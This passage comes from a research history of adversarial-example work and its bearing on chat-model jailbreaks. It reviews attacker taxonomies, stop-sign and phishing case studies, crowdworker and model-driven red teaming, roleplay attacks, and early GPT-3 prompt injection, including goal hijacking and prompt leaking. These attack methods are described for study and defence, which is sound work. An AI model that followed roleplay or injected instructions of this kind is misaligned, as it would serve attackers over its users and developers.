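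This argument is relevant to chat models because developers often train them with a learned reward that predicts which answers people will prefer. But it does not predict jailbreaks, which could occur even if the reward correctly gave a low score to every harmful answer. Developers would still train the chat model on only some of the prompts that people could write, and the model might comply with a harmful prompt that was very different from those.

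The argument applies more directly to a model that screens a chat model's answers. Hendrycks pointed out that people and AI systems will watch for destructive behaviour, and that these monitors must also resist attack. A jailbreaker facing such a monitor has to find a harmful answer that the monitor allows, which is the same task as finding an error in a learned reward.

### Was a jailbreak security or misuse?

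The Stanford report on foundation models covers language models much more extensively. Tramèr, Kuditipudi and Li wrote its chapter on security and privacy, which groups threats by what an attacker damages: the secrecy of data or models, the correctness of a system's behaviour, or its availability to users. Adversarial examples belong to the second group, along with data poisoning. The chapter then discusses four risks particularly relevant to foundation models.

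| Risk | Example in the report |
|---|---|
| Single point of failure | An attack on one model may also work on every application built from it |
| Data poisoning | Changing two of 3 million training examples can cause a chosen error in a model like CLIP |
| Function creep, or use beyond the original purpose | People could use CLIP for face recognition, which its documentation rules out |
| Conflicts between text and images | A self-driving car might read the word "green" on a billboard as a green light |

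In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Tramèr and colleagues compared a foundation model to an operating system. Many programs depend on the same operating system, so a flaw in it can expose all of them, which gives attackers good reason to look for one. But its maker can also spend much more on security than the maker of any one program. A foundation model could similarly be a "choke point", where one strong defence protects many applications, though application developers would still need some protections of their own.

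This comparison works well for chat models, because a company that trains a model to refuse harmful requests can protect every product that uses the model, and a prompt that defeats the training may work in many of those products. But Tramèr and colleagues defined adversarial examples against a foundation model as small changes to an input that make the model represent it very differently. Their main evidence about language models was the GPT-2 trigger that Wallace and colleagues had found. The chapter doesn't describe any case in which a user rewrites a request so that a model will stop refusing it.

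Antoine Bosselut, Shelby Grossman and Ben Newman covered harmful uses in a separate chapter on misuse. They defined misuse as deliberately using a model for its intended function, such as generating language, in order to cause harm. Security problems, by contrast, involve attackers who exploit a model's vulnerabilities or unintended abilities.

A jailbreak involves both misuse and a security problem. The user asks a chat model to write something, which is its intended use, but wants to cause harm with the result, which is misuse. Because the developers have trained the model to refuse, the user also has to find a weakness in that training, which makes it a security problem. Function creep comes closest to joining the two categories, since it concerns harmful uses and appears in the security chapter. But it happens because developers cannot foresee or restrict everything a general model might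 do, and a person can use CLIP for face recognition, for example, without having to trick it.

The separation was reasonable in 2021. Bosselut, Grossman and Newman were mainly concerned about propaganda and harassment, and the obstacles they discussed were cost and quality. One Russian influence operation had a budget of $12.2 million in 2017, and a later campaign paid American freelancers $75 to $200 per article. A model such as GPT-3 made mistakes, but a few editors could fix them for less than the cost of hiring writers. They did not list refusals by the model as an obstacle, so in their examples a propagandist had no need to attack it.

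They did expect a contest between people producing harmful content and people trying to detect it. Companies offering these models would need rules for users and systems for spotting abuse, while attackers could quickly generate new versions until one escaped detection. Jailbreakers work in quite a similar way, but they first have to get the model to write the harmful text, while these attackers are trying to get finished text past a detector.

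In the AI safety chapter of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Alex Tamkin, Geoff Keeling, Jack Ryan and Sydney von Arx wrote that small changes in wording can greatly affect how well a model performs. GPT-3, for example, became much better at addition when users put commas in the numbers. Since nobody can try every possible prompt, they argued, it is hard to be sure that a model can't do a given task. They were discussing how to measure what models can do, but the same reasoning shows why jailbreaks are hard to prevent, since a developer cannot check that a model will refuse every wording of a harmful request.

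### Did the agendas foresee jailbreaks?

The agendas anticipated what people would want from chat models and how hard it would be to verify a safeguard, but they anticipated the attack itself much less well.

The best evidence of foresight is that researchers described parts of the problem specifically. By 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues had written about prompting a model for bomb instructions and had warned that an ability might survive attempts to remove it. In the 2022 essay, Hendrycks listed users who might "intentionally misalign a model" among the hazards that anomaly detectors could help catch. That phrase covers jailbreaks, but it could equally describe retraining a model or tampering with its data. The essay does not explain how a user would do this.

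In the same essay, Hendrycks explained that researchers often studied images because gradient-based attacks on them were so strong, while attacks on text were weaker and often did not use gradients. He reasoned that future attackers would be more capable, so it made sense to practise against the most powerful attacks available. This is a good reason to study images if the eventual opponent is an AI system searching for errors in a learned reward, but it is a poor guide to what an ordinary person can do to a chat model. A person can write a persuasive prompt without gradients. Hendrycks also acknowledged that little knowledge seemed to be passing between research on images and research on text.

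The agendas' breadth also makes it easy to give them too much credit, because a document that lists dozens of hazards is likely to mention some part of whatever goes wrong later. A better test is what researchers would have done if they had followed the advice. Those who took up the monitoring problems in "Unsolved Problems" might have built tests for dangerous abilities, methods for removing them and detectors for malicious users, all of which are useful against jailbreaks. Those who took up its robustness problems would have had good reasons to move beyond Lp attacks, but the examples would have led them to malware, copyright filters and cameras. Neither set of problems included training a language model to refuse requests and then trying to persuade it to comply.

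## Why did some researchers say small-perturbation attacks did not matter in practice?

Their main reason was that real attackers don't have to keep their changes small. Someone who wants to fool a self-driving car or a spam filter can usually make an obvious change, which takes less skill and often works better. In 2021, "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" advised researchers to look beyond Lp attacks, but people in the field had been making similar criticisms since 2017. Most of these sceptics still thought robustness was important but objected to the kind that researchers were measuring.

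### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues made the fullest case in 2018. They reviewed recent papers on defences and found that well over fifty used nearly the same rules, those of the standard Lp game. Many said their work would make real systems more secure, but they rarely discussed a real attacker who would have to follow those rules. Goodfellow, one of the five authors, had helped to set up the game.

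Gilmer and colleagues started from what an attacker is free to submit, and distinguished five cases.

| Type of attack | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so slightly that people can't tell | None found |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector |
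| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine to a person | Wearing a disguise to get past face-recognition cameras while guards watch |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required message or function | Spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

In some attacks, the attacker has no need to keep the changes small. People who watch a pirated boxing match want the attacker to succeed, and they will put up with cropping, a wide border or a recording of a TV screen. A group of banned visitors can send whichever member is easiest to disguise, and the disguise doesn't have to resemble any particular face. A spammer can write a new message from scratch, as long as it still advertises the product.

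Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make an indistinguishable change, and found no compelling example. Attackers may prefer to be subtle, because a subtle attack is easier to deny and may go unnoticed for longer. But if a subtle attack fails, they can make a bigger change or start with a different input.

Lp norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible but usually counts as a large change. At a sharp edge between black and white, the shift changes pixels by all 255 brightness steps, while a typical limit in these experiments was eight.

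### Knocking over the stop sign

Researchers most often justified studying small changes with the example of an attacker who slightly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car fails to recognise it and crashes. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that someone with that goal could simply put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of a different sign, or knock it over.

A rough way to compare these methods is the average cost of one success:

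cost of an attempt / probability that it works

A subtle pattern takes effort and expertise to design, and it may not fool the particular model in the car. Knocking the sign over requires no knowledge of machine learning and works every time, whatever the light, distance or angle, so it is better on both parts of the formula.

Signs also blow over in the wind, and some junctions that should have a stop sign don't have one. A car that crashes whenever it misses a sign is therefore unsafe even if nobody attacks it. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that it was worth making a sign classifier resist tiny changes if it then made more mistakes on ordinary signs.

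They found similar problems with other popular examples. Some researchers had suggested that a driver could alter a number plate slightly so that traffic cameras misread it. But people may review the photographs, so the driver would do better with a clear spray that makes the plate unreadable to people as well. Others had imagined a cheque that a cash machine would read as a larger amount, but a bank teller who looked at the picture would reverse the payment. In both cases, a change that fools only the model isn't enough, because a person may also look at the image.

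### Would an altered sign fool a moving car?

A year earlier, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, had questioned whether altered stop signs would work. A car's camera captures a sign from many distances and angles, and a pattern that fools a model at one distance may blur at another. Most earlier attacks had also targeted classifiers, which receive a picture that is mostly the sign, whereas a car needs a detector, which must find the sign in a wider scene.

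Lu and colleagues altered 100 pictures of stop signs to fool a detector called YOLO, printed them on ordinary paper and photographed the prints. The table shows how often YOLO detected the signs.

| Printed sign | From 0.5 metres | From 1.5 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 57% | 29% |
| The same method in repeated small steps | 29% | 27% |
| Szegedy's original method | 34% | 33% |

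At the shorter distance, the two stronger attacks cut the detection rate roughly in half. At the longer distance, none of the attacks made much difference, though YOLO also missed most of the unaltered signs. An attack built against a separate sign classifier did better from further away, cutting YOLO's detection rate from 30% to 7%, but that test used only 30 pictures.

Lu and colleagues then printed the altered signs, fixed them to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely misclassified the signs. It labelled one a sports ball in two frames and got the rest right, so a car that took a majority vote over recent frames would still have stopped. The researchers wrote that adversarial examples might turn out to be "a curiosity with little practical impact" if nobody could build an attack that worked from most viewpoints.

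This was a weak test, because none of the three attacks took account of changes in viewpoint. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), which appeared the same month, described an attack that optimised a pattern over a range of viewpoints at once. Solid objects made with this method fooled classifiers from many angles.

That December, three of the researchers behind the driving test built an attack of this kind against detectors. For a pattern T on the sign, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, solved this problem:

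minimise over T: the average over video frames of [ the highest stop-sign score given to any part of the frame ]

If the highest score in a frame is low, the detector finds no stop sign there. The attack averages over frames filmed as a car approaches, so the pattern has to work at many distances.

The pattern worked on new videos when the researchers added it digitally, and it also fooled YOLO, although they had built it against another detector. But the changes were large and obvious. When they printed three versions and drove past them, two fooled the detector only occasionally. The third, which had by far the most extreme pattern, was more effective, though poor contrast with a tree behind it may have helped.

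Lu and colleagues had therefore answered their own question by showing that some attacks worked from many viewpoints, so adversarial examples were more than a curiosity. But these attacks were easy to notice, and an attacker willing to cover a stop sign with a garish pattern could just as easily cover it with a bag.

### Defences that stopped only small changes

Gilmer and colleagues also tested whether a defence against small changes would help against an attacker who could make larger ones. They chose Mądry's handwritten-digit model, the best defence of its kind, and allowed any change that left the digit readable. One attack changed only background pixels, those more than two steps from any bright part of the digit. People could still read every digit, but the model's accuracy fell to 0%.

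A cruder attack drew a straight line across the picture in a random direction. It needed only the model's answers and typically found an error within about six tries.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had hoped that learning to defend against small perturbations, as measured by an Lp norm, would help with harder problems. Gilmer and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the best defences were trained directly to score well on this task and did not seem to help against other kinds of attack.

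The co-authors disagreed about defences that increase mistakes on ordinary images. Gilmer and most of the others thought researchers should assume that such a defence makes a system less secure, since attackers can look for those mistakes and use them. Goodfellow thought it mattered more how easily attackers could find and repeat an error. The fast gradient sign method, for example, produces one altered version of each image. These versions are a tiny share of all possible images, but an undefended model gets most of them wrong, and anyone with the formula can find them.

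### Reasons to study small changes anyway

Gilmer and colleagues accepted that a problem can be worth studying even if no attacker would ever exploit it. They asked researchers either to describe a realistic attacker or to give a reason other than security for their work. Goodfellow added in a footnote that such basic research might later help with security.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, gives two reasons to study small-perturbation attacks. One is to measure progress towards human abilities, since such small changes do not fool people. The other is to find out how badly a model can behave. Ordinary testing is poor at this because it mostly samples typical inputs. If a fault affects one input in a billion, a test on a million random inputs has about a 0.1% chance of finding it, while an attack searches for it directly.

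*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) made a similar case, calling performance under attack a simpler stand-in for worst-case behaviour. But it warned that a score is useful only if the attack would have found any error that existed, and attacks often would not have. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 defences that other researchers had shown to be weaker than first reported. They also wrote that a test is suspect if a defence seems to do better against a stronger attacker. This should be impossible, because a stronger attacker can always copy a weaker one.

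Small changes can also prove that a model is not robust. Let S be the set of small changes to an image, and C the larger set of changes that preserve its content. If every change in S is also in C, then

the maximum of L over C ≥ the maximum of L over S

where L is the loss. A model that fails against small changes must therefore also fail against an attacker who can make larger ones. Rando and colleagues accordingly describe resistance to Lp attacks as necessary for robustness but not sufficient. Mądry's digit model, which failed when attackers altered the background, shows why it isn't sufficient.

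This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the models are sound. It is less persuasive against Gilmer, because a system can be secure even if the model inside it is not. In the cheque example, the teller protects the bank even if the cash machine is easy to fool.

In the reply most relevant to chat models, Rando and colleagues argued in 2025 that there was little hope of securing language models if the field couldn't make progress on easier problems that are narrow and well defined, such as defending against small changes to images.

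This argument for pessimism is reasonable, but it depends on jailbreaks being harder to defend against than attacks on image classifiers. Rando and colleagues discuss the opposing view that they are easier, because a chat model only has to avoid certain answers, while an image classifier must label some pictures "guacamole" and not others. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into several innocent-looking questions, so it is hard even to define what the model must refuse.

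### What were real attackers doing?

By 2019 some of the best-known researchers who designed attacks had similar doubts. In a talk that September, *Developments in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Tramèr (2019) asked whether small perturbations were an over-studied toy problem, and cited Goodfellow's view that solving this problem would not make machine learning secure.

In his 2021 slides *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini asked, "Do we have real attacks yet?" He scored published attacks on whether they contained new ideas, targeted a real system and assumed a realistic attacker. The first few each failed at least one test, but an attack on ad blockers passed all three.

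Small-perturbation attacks suit ad blocking unusually well. Website owners lose money when a program detects and hides their adverts, but they also want the adverts to keep looking good. They can study the program because it runs in the user's browser. In 2019, researchers fooled seven such programs with altered adverts, advert labels and ordinary web content. Ad blocking is probably the closest anyone came to the example that Gilmer and colleagues could not find, although a visibly altered advert can still work.

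Carlini suggested content filters and malware detectors as further targets. Attackers can send a content filter only a limited number of queries and don't know how it processes images. According to the slides, Lp perturbations "don't matter" for malware.

The best evidence about real attackers appeared on 29 December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release, but the data were all older. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) brought together academics and security staff from companies including Meta and Norton. They thought Gilmer and colleagues had focused too much on images and neural networks, so they studied systems that companies were using against spam and phishing.

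At Facebook, a spammer has to get past four layers of defence. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behaviour, such as posting too fast. Only the fourth examines the content, and most attacks in research papers target that layer. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer stopped them. An attack that sends thousands of queries in a short time would probably fail at the first layer.

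The second case study examined a commercial detector that uses images of web pages to spot phishing sites, which imitate real companies' sites to steal passwords. In July 2022, its results were uncertain for 9,174 pages that imitated the most popular targets. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these pages until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20). None of these tricks required computing a gradient, and phishers had used similar ones for decades.

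Apruzzese and colleagues admitted that they couldn't be certain how the attackers had made these pages. Their sample also included only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A gradient-based attack that worked well would produce a wrong classification with high confidence, as Athalye's did with the cat picture, so the researchers would never have seen those pages. The study therefore can't establish that sophisticated tricks were rare, even though it shows that simple ones were common.

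The third case was a 2021 contest to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded completely. The winners used 320 queries and the fourth-placed team used 9,982. Research papers usually measure the effort behind an attack by its number of queries, but that is a poor measure of the skill and time it takes. The winning team of two relied on expert knowledge of how web pages work and finished on day 42, while one person working alone had finished on day 12 with 608 queries.

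Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed all 88 papers on attacks and defences that four leading security conferences had published from 2019 to 2021. The proportions were:

- 89% considered only neural networks
- 63% ran their tests on images
- 20% experimented on real systems
- 5% tested malware, phishing or network intrusion

Companies seemed fairly unconcerned. The head of AI at the security firm Sophos said that calculating an adversarial example took far less work than building a tool to produce many varied attacks with no telltale marks. Sophos already faced plenty of attacks that got past its detectors in other ways. A search of a database of over 1,600 reports of AI failures returned two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Companies often keep attacks secret, so the true numbers were presumably higher. Still, nothing in these case studies suggests that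 30% of cyberattacks involved adversarial examples, data poisoning or model theft by 2022, as the research firm Gartner had predicted in 2020.

### Most sceptics still cared about robustness

Few of the sceptics claimed that attacks on machine learning in general didn't matter. Gilmer and colleagues described many attackers they considered real, such as spammers and people who post intimate pictures of others without consent. Carlini wanted researchers to attack and defend real systems. Apruzzese and colleagues wrote that no one could rule out powerful attackers turning to machine-learning models in future.

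*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) likewise criticised the field for concentrating on small pixel changes to the inputs of standalone vision models, but it attributed adversarial examples to fundamental flaws in neural networks. In the 2024 talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini said that getting a model to label a picture of a cat as guacamole was "not a real threat", but that it pointed to something fundamental about how easily models can be made to fail.

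In their July 2017 paper, Lu and colleagues came closest to saying that robustness didn't matter. But even they considered only existing attacks on one kind of system, and their conclusion was conditional.

If the sceptics are right that small-perturbation attacks are unrealistic, people who attack a chat model will probably use other methods. Those methods may still work, and Gilmer's experiments suggest that attackers with more freedom do better.

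### Where does a jailbreak fit?

Gilmer and colleagues described no scenarios involving a model that writes text, so placing a jailbreak among their five types is an inference. Someone jailbreaking a chat model has no original prompt to stay close to, which rules out the first two types. Usually nobody else is watching, so the prompt doesn't have to look innocent either.

Jailbreaks belong to the last two types, content-constrained and unconstrained attacks, which are the furthest from the Lp game. Someone who only wants to embarrass the developer with any offensive reply can use any input, so that attack is unconstrained. Someone who wants the answer to a particular question is content-constrained, like a spammer, because the prompt has to convey the question, though it can do so in any wording, language or fictional setting.

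Prompt injection is different because the attacker may hide instructions in an email or web page that somebody else will read. The text then has to look harmless or escape notice, which makes it a non-suspicious input. Invisible characters would help, but an attacker could also put the instructions where people rarely look.

Gilmer and colleagues described something much like the public jailbreaking of ChatGPT. A popular phone app called "Not Hotdog" told users whether a picture contained a hot dog, and people posted pictures on Twitter that had fooled it, including one of a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. They did this for fun, apparently without special expertise or access to the model, and did not try to keep the changes small.

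Jailbreaks support the sceptics' view that attackers would ignore the small-change rule and try simple methods first. They fit less well with the sceptics' argument that the rest of a system often makes up for a weak model. A bank teller can reverse a payment and a car can be built to cope with a missing sign, but a chat model sends its answer straight to the attacker, who already has it by the time anyone reviews the conversation. Developers can still add other safeguards, such as account checks and filters on the model's answers, but the model's own refusals matter more than a stop-sign classifier's accuracy did.

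### The argument since ChatGPT

Researchers still disagree about how realistic their attacks should be. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) compared the six most-studied kinds of attack with the way organisations use AI. It found that all six could apply in practice, so the older research was closer to practice than its harshest critics had suggested. It also found realistic situations that nobody had studied.

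The complaint about language-model research is almost the reverse. Researchers now usually let the attacker type anything, as Gilmer and colleagues would have wanted, and Rando and colleagues say this has made it hard to compare defences or measure progress. Rando's co-authors include Carlini and Tramèr, who had both questioned the small-perturbation (Lp) setting.

Rando and colleagues think research can either expose a real danger or improve scientific understanding, and that each paper should state which it is trying to do. Attacks on real products are useful for exposing danger, even if "harm" is vaguely defined. To improve understanding, they recommend narrow problems like the Lp game. They mention, for example, jailbreaks that may add only a fixed number of words to the start of a prompt, a limit no real attacker would obey.

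*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) makes a similar recommendation but acknowledges that simpler problems could widen the gap between research and real threats. Real attackers rarely face a language model on its own, because developers surround it with other safeguards. The paper also concedes that people working directly on real systems had found important weaknesses that automatic attacks had missed.

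## Did anyone foresee attacks written in plain language?

Yes, but most of the people who did worked outside image robustness. As early as 2016, users got a public chatbot to write abuse by sending it ordinary messages. Researchers at Facebook, DeepMind and Anthropic later studied how people might do the same to newer models. In September 2022, hobbyists and software developers showed that a single sentence could make GPT-3 ignore its instructions.

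### Crowdworkers against a filter

Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after users got it to post offensive messages on Twitter. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) cited Tay as a reason to expect attacks on any system that produces or polices conversation. The researchers, working at Facebook, trained a classifier to recognise offensive messages, using comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, and then asked crowdworkers to get offensive messages past it. Workers scored a point for each offensive message that the classifier marked as safe, with five points available and two tries for each. After collecting 1,000 such messages, the researchers retrained the classifier on them and started another round.

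The workers' average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. It rose to 2.89 when they could see part of a conversation and had to write the next line. The classifier had only learned to classify messages one at a time, but an encouraging reply that is harmless in most conversations can be harmful when someone has asked about hurting themselves.

Dinan and colleagues also compared 100 messages from the first round with 100 that workers had written without a classifier to fool. None of the first-round messages contained profanity, compared with 13% of the others. The first-round messages more often used negation (23% against 12%) and figurative language (19% against 11%).

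Training on ordinary insults gave little protection against these attacks. The researchers scored classifiers by F1, which combines the share of offensive messages caught with the share of warnings that are correct. On attacks from the third round, a classifier trained on ordinary offensive messages scored 13.7 out of 100, while one trained on all three rounds of attacks scored 59.9. But the classifier trained on attacks scored 78.0 on Wikipedia comments, below the original classifier's 83.3. Image researchers had found a similar trade-off with adversarial training.

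Dinan and colleagues suggested trying the method on models that generate text. A team that included Dinan did so the following year in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020). They asked crowdworkers to chat with several chatbots and goad them into unsafe replies, because people could attack a chatbot in the same way after its release.

The workers produced 5,784 conversations containing 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages were offensive, and the chatbots wrote a third of those. If the chatbots wrote half of all the messages, just over a quarter of their replies were offensive. Workers got these offensive replies mostly by using offensive language themselves or asking inappropriate questions.

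Xu and colleagues used these conversations to train a filter that checks both the user's messages and the chatbot's. When the filter detects a problem, the chatbot gives a fixed, noncommittal reply or changes the subject. They also trained a chatbot to behave safely without a filter, by putting safe replies into its training conversations wherever a classifier had found something unsafe. They reported that the new methods made chatbots safer than existing ones without making them less engaging.

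This was already close to jailbreaking, because a user wrote ordinary messages to a chatbot that developers trained to respond safely. The main difference was that the workers wanted offensive remarks, while many later jailbreakers wanted help with something harmful.

### Letting a model write the attacks

Red teaming means searching for inputs that make a system misbehave. People are slow and expensive at this, so Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a language model as the attacker in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. One copy of Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, wrote questions for a chatbot based on another copy. A classifier trained on Xu's conversations judged whether each reply was offensive.

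At first, the attacker simply listed questions that one might ask a person. It wrote half a million, and 3.7% of them drew offensive replies. The researchers then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the chatbot's reply was offensive. To stop it from repeating one successful question, they also penalised it for drifting too far from its original way of writing. The quantity that training tried to minimise was

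(1 − α) × (attack loss) + α × (drift)

The attack loss falls as the replies become more offensive, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α at 0.3, more than 40% of the questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% of all the questions contained the same word. With α at 0.4, the questions were about as varied and effective as those Xu's paid attackers wrote.

Perez and colleagues wanted questions in natural language, because the text that gradient searches find often looks arbitrary or unintelligible and is unlike what users normally write. They still expected some findings about adversarial examples to apply. They wrote that attacks often transfer between models, so someone who has broken one language model may find the next one easier to break. They also warned that outsiders could use language models to attack commercial systems automatically, and would need only one successful attack.

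Perez and colleagues were more hopeful about developers searching for attacks before release, which they thought could make a model "much harder to exploit". Developers can test without limits on the number of queries, inspect the model's internals and fix problems before anyone else finds them.

### Attacks on models trained to be harmless

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic asked 324 crowdworkers to make an AI assistant behave badly, and collected 38,961 attacks. The model behind the assistant had 2.7 billion, 13 billion or 52 billion parameters and was prepared in one of four ways.

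| Kind of model | How the researchers prepared it | Were larger versions harder to attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Showed it one sample conversation | No |
| Prompted | Showed it 14 conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | No |
| Rejection sampling | Had it write 16 replies and kept the two that a second model rated least harmful | No, but it was the hardest kind to attack overall |
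| Reinforcement learning | Trained it to write replies that the second model rated highly | Yes on an automatic score, but not in the attackers' own ratings |

Making a model larger therefore did not, by itself, clearly protect it. The reinforcement learning result resembles Carmon's finding that extra data helped image classifiers only when they also trained on attacks. But the automatic score came from the same kind of rating model that supplied the reward during training, so it may make the improvement look larger than it was.

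The attackers' own ratings were not very reliable either. Three reviewers rated a sample of the conversations again, and their agreement with the attackers was only 0.32 on a standard scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ganguli and colleagues were also unsure whether crowdworkers could judge answers about weapons or chemistry. The models that used rejection sampling had a different problem, which was that they often avoided harm by being evasive.

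The most important result for jailbreaking came from the researchers' own informal attempts. The model trained by reinforcement learning produced harmful and offensive text when they asked it to play a malevolent character. They called these requests "roleplay attacks" and explained that the attacks exploited the model's helpfulness. These plain-language jailbreaks worked on a model trained to be harmless, about three months before ChatGPT's release.

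Despite its size, the crowdworkers' dataset contained no roleplay attacks. It also contained no attacks involving computer code, although the models had trained partly on Python programs. Ganguli and colleagues described the range of possible harms as unknown and unbounded, and expected it to grow as models improved.

### Adversarial training with human attackers

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tested whether the image field's main defence could make a language system extremely reliable. They deliberately chose a simple task. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, which was not allowed to introduce an injury to any character. A second model estimated the chance that the new sentence introduced one, and rejected the sentence if the estimate was above about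 0.2%.

This filter rejected more than half of the proposed sentences, but readers liked the remaining ones almost as much as unfiltered ones. The researchers then trained the filter on three kinds of attack. Contractors first wrote descriptions of injuries that the filter would miss, and GPT-3 paraphrased them. Contractors then rewrote other passages with a tool that used gradients to highlight influential words and suggested replacements that lowered the filter's estimate that the passage described an injury. The tool resembled HotFlip, but a person chose which changes to make.

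| Measure | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary story text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time an attacker needed to find a failure, but at these rates someone using the tool for eight hours would still find about 18, compared with 37 before. The contractors' later examples tended to be less serious, but the researchers found more serious ones when they used the tool themselves. The failure rate on ordinary text did not change, but it was already so low that the test could have missed a small improvement.

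Fooling this filter was also easier in one respect than jailbreaking a chat model, because contractors could write the injurious sentence themselves and didn't have to get the story-writing model to produce it.

Ziegler and colleagues thought larger models would make fewer mistakes but leave researchers in much the same situation, since even the best models of the time failed to understand many things that people understand. They hoped better attack tools and better ways of measuring reliability would lead to stronger results.

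### Instructions hidden in ordinary text

The first widely discussed prompt injections came from people using GPT-3. After his translation example, Goodside tried the obvious defence of warning the model that the text might contain directions designed to trick it, and GPT-3 still followed them. He then proposed putting the user's text in quotation marks within a fixed format, but another programmer found a way around that too.

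Within days, users were doing this to a recruitment startup's Twitter bot, which used GPT-3 to reply to posts about remote work. They made it reveal its instructions and write absurd accusations.

Willison compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a form and a badly written program runs them. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately. Willison hoped language models could offer a similar separation but did not know whether it was feasible. One GPT-3 model already had separate fields for instructions and input, but attacks in the input field still worked.

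Four days later, Willison (2022) was more worried in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*. He wrote that a defence stopping 99% of attacks would only delay the attackers, and that each new version of a model might undo earlier fixes. He also pointed out, before ChatGPT was released, that anyone who could write a sentence in any human language was a potential attacker, so attackers would not need technical skill.

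Academics were already studying such attacks. Willison linked to a new paper by Branch and colleagues, *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples*. Its title applies the image field's term "adversarial examples" to attacks that people write by hand.

*Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022), posted 13 days before ChatGPT's release, measured the problem more systematically. (This was Fábio Perez, not Ethan Perez of the DeepMind study.) The paper tested two kinds of attack on 35 sample applications from OpenAI's website. Goal hijacking makes the model print the attacker's text instead of doing its task, and prompt leaking makes it reveal the developer's instructions.

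Goal hijacking succeeded 58.6% of the time against the newest GPT-3 model tested, compared with 13.8% to 30.5% against four others, probably because a model that is better at following instructions is also better at following an attacker's. The result was evidence against the hope that more capable models would naturally resist attack. Prompt leaking was less reliable, with success rates between 2.9% and 23.6%, and depended heavily on wording.

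Perez and Ribeiro concluded that people with little skill could exploit GPT-3 easily, partly because its answers varied from one attempt to the next.

### How much came from image research?

Image researchers contributed some of the ideas and a few of the people, but other fields contributed more.

| Work | Where it came from | Connection with image robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Dinan and colleagues | Dialogue research at Facebook | Took its method from software security and language research |
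| Xu and colleagues | Dialogue research at Facebook | Extended Dinan's method to chatbots |
| Perez and colleagues | DeepMind and New York University | Used findings on transfer by Szegedy, Papernot and others |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Alignment research at Redwood | Adapted adversarial training |
| Ganguli and colleagues | Anthropic | Three co-authors had worked on image attacks |
| Goodside and Willison | People experimenting with GPT-3 | Willison's main comparison was with SQL injection |

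In 2019, Dinan and colleagues called adversarial training a popular topic, but the Goodfellow paper they cited for it was about generating images with two competing networks, not about adversarial examples. Like many researchers at the time, they thought attacks found by algorithms were harder to apply to text than to images.

The most direct connection is *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, a 2018 paper whose six authors included Carlini, Goodfellow, Tom Brown, Catherine Olsson and Paul Christiano. Ziegler and colleagues, whose project Christiano had proposed, cited it when they explained that, unlike most image researchers, they did not limit attackers to small changes. Brown and Olsson later co-authored work with Ganguli at Anthropic, as did Stanislav Fort, who had shown that small changes to an image could easily fool CLIP.

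There were also informal contacts. Uesato, whose work on unlabelled images had improved adversarial training, appears in the acknowledgments of both the DeepMind and Redwood papers. Schulman, who co-wrote "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", gave feedback on the Redwood paper.

Some robustness researchers who worked on language models before ChatGPT concentrated on other attacks. Perez and colleagues cited two papers by Carlini and co-authors, from 2019 and 2021, as evidence that language models could reveal private details from their training data, and checked their own chatbot for the same problem. Its replies contained 825 different strings formatted like US social security numbers, of which 32 appeared in the training data and one might have been real. The chatbot also repeated 749 email addresses from that data.

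Others, including Tramèr and El-Mhamdi, had written about data poisoning. Neither kind of attack depends on persuading a trained model to misbehave. However, a few papers are too small a sample to show how the whole field divided its time.

### Did image researchers expect persuasion to be the main attack?

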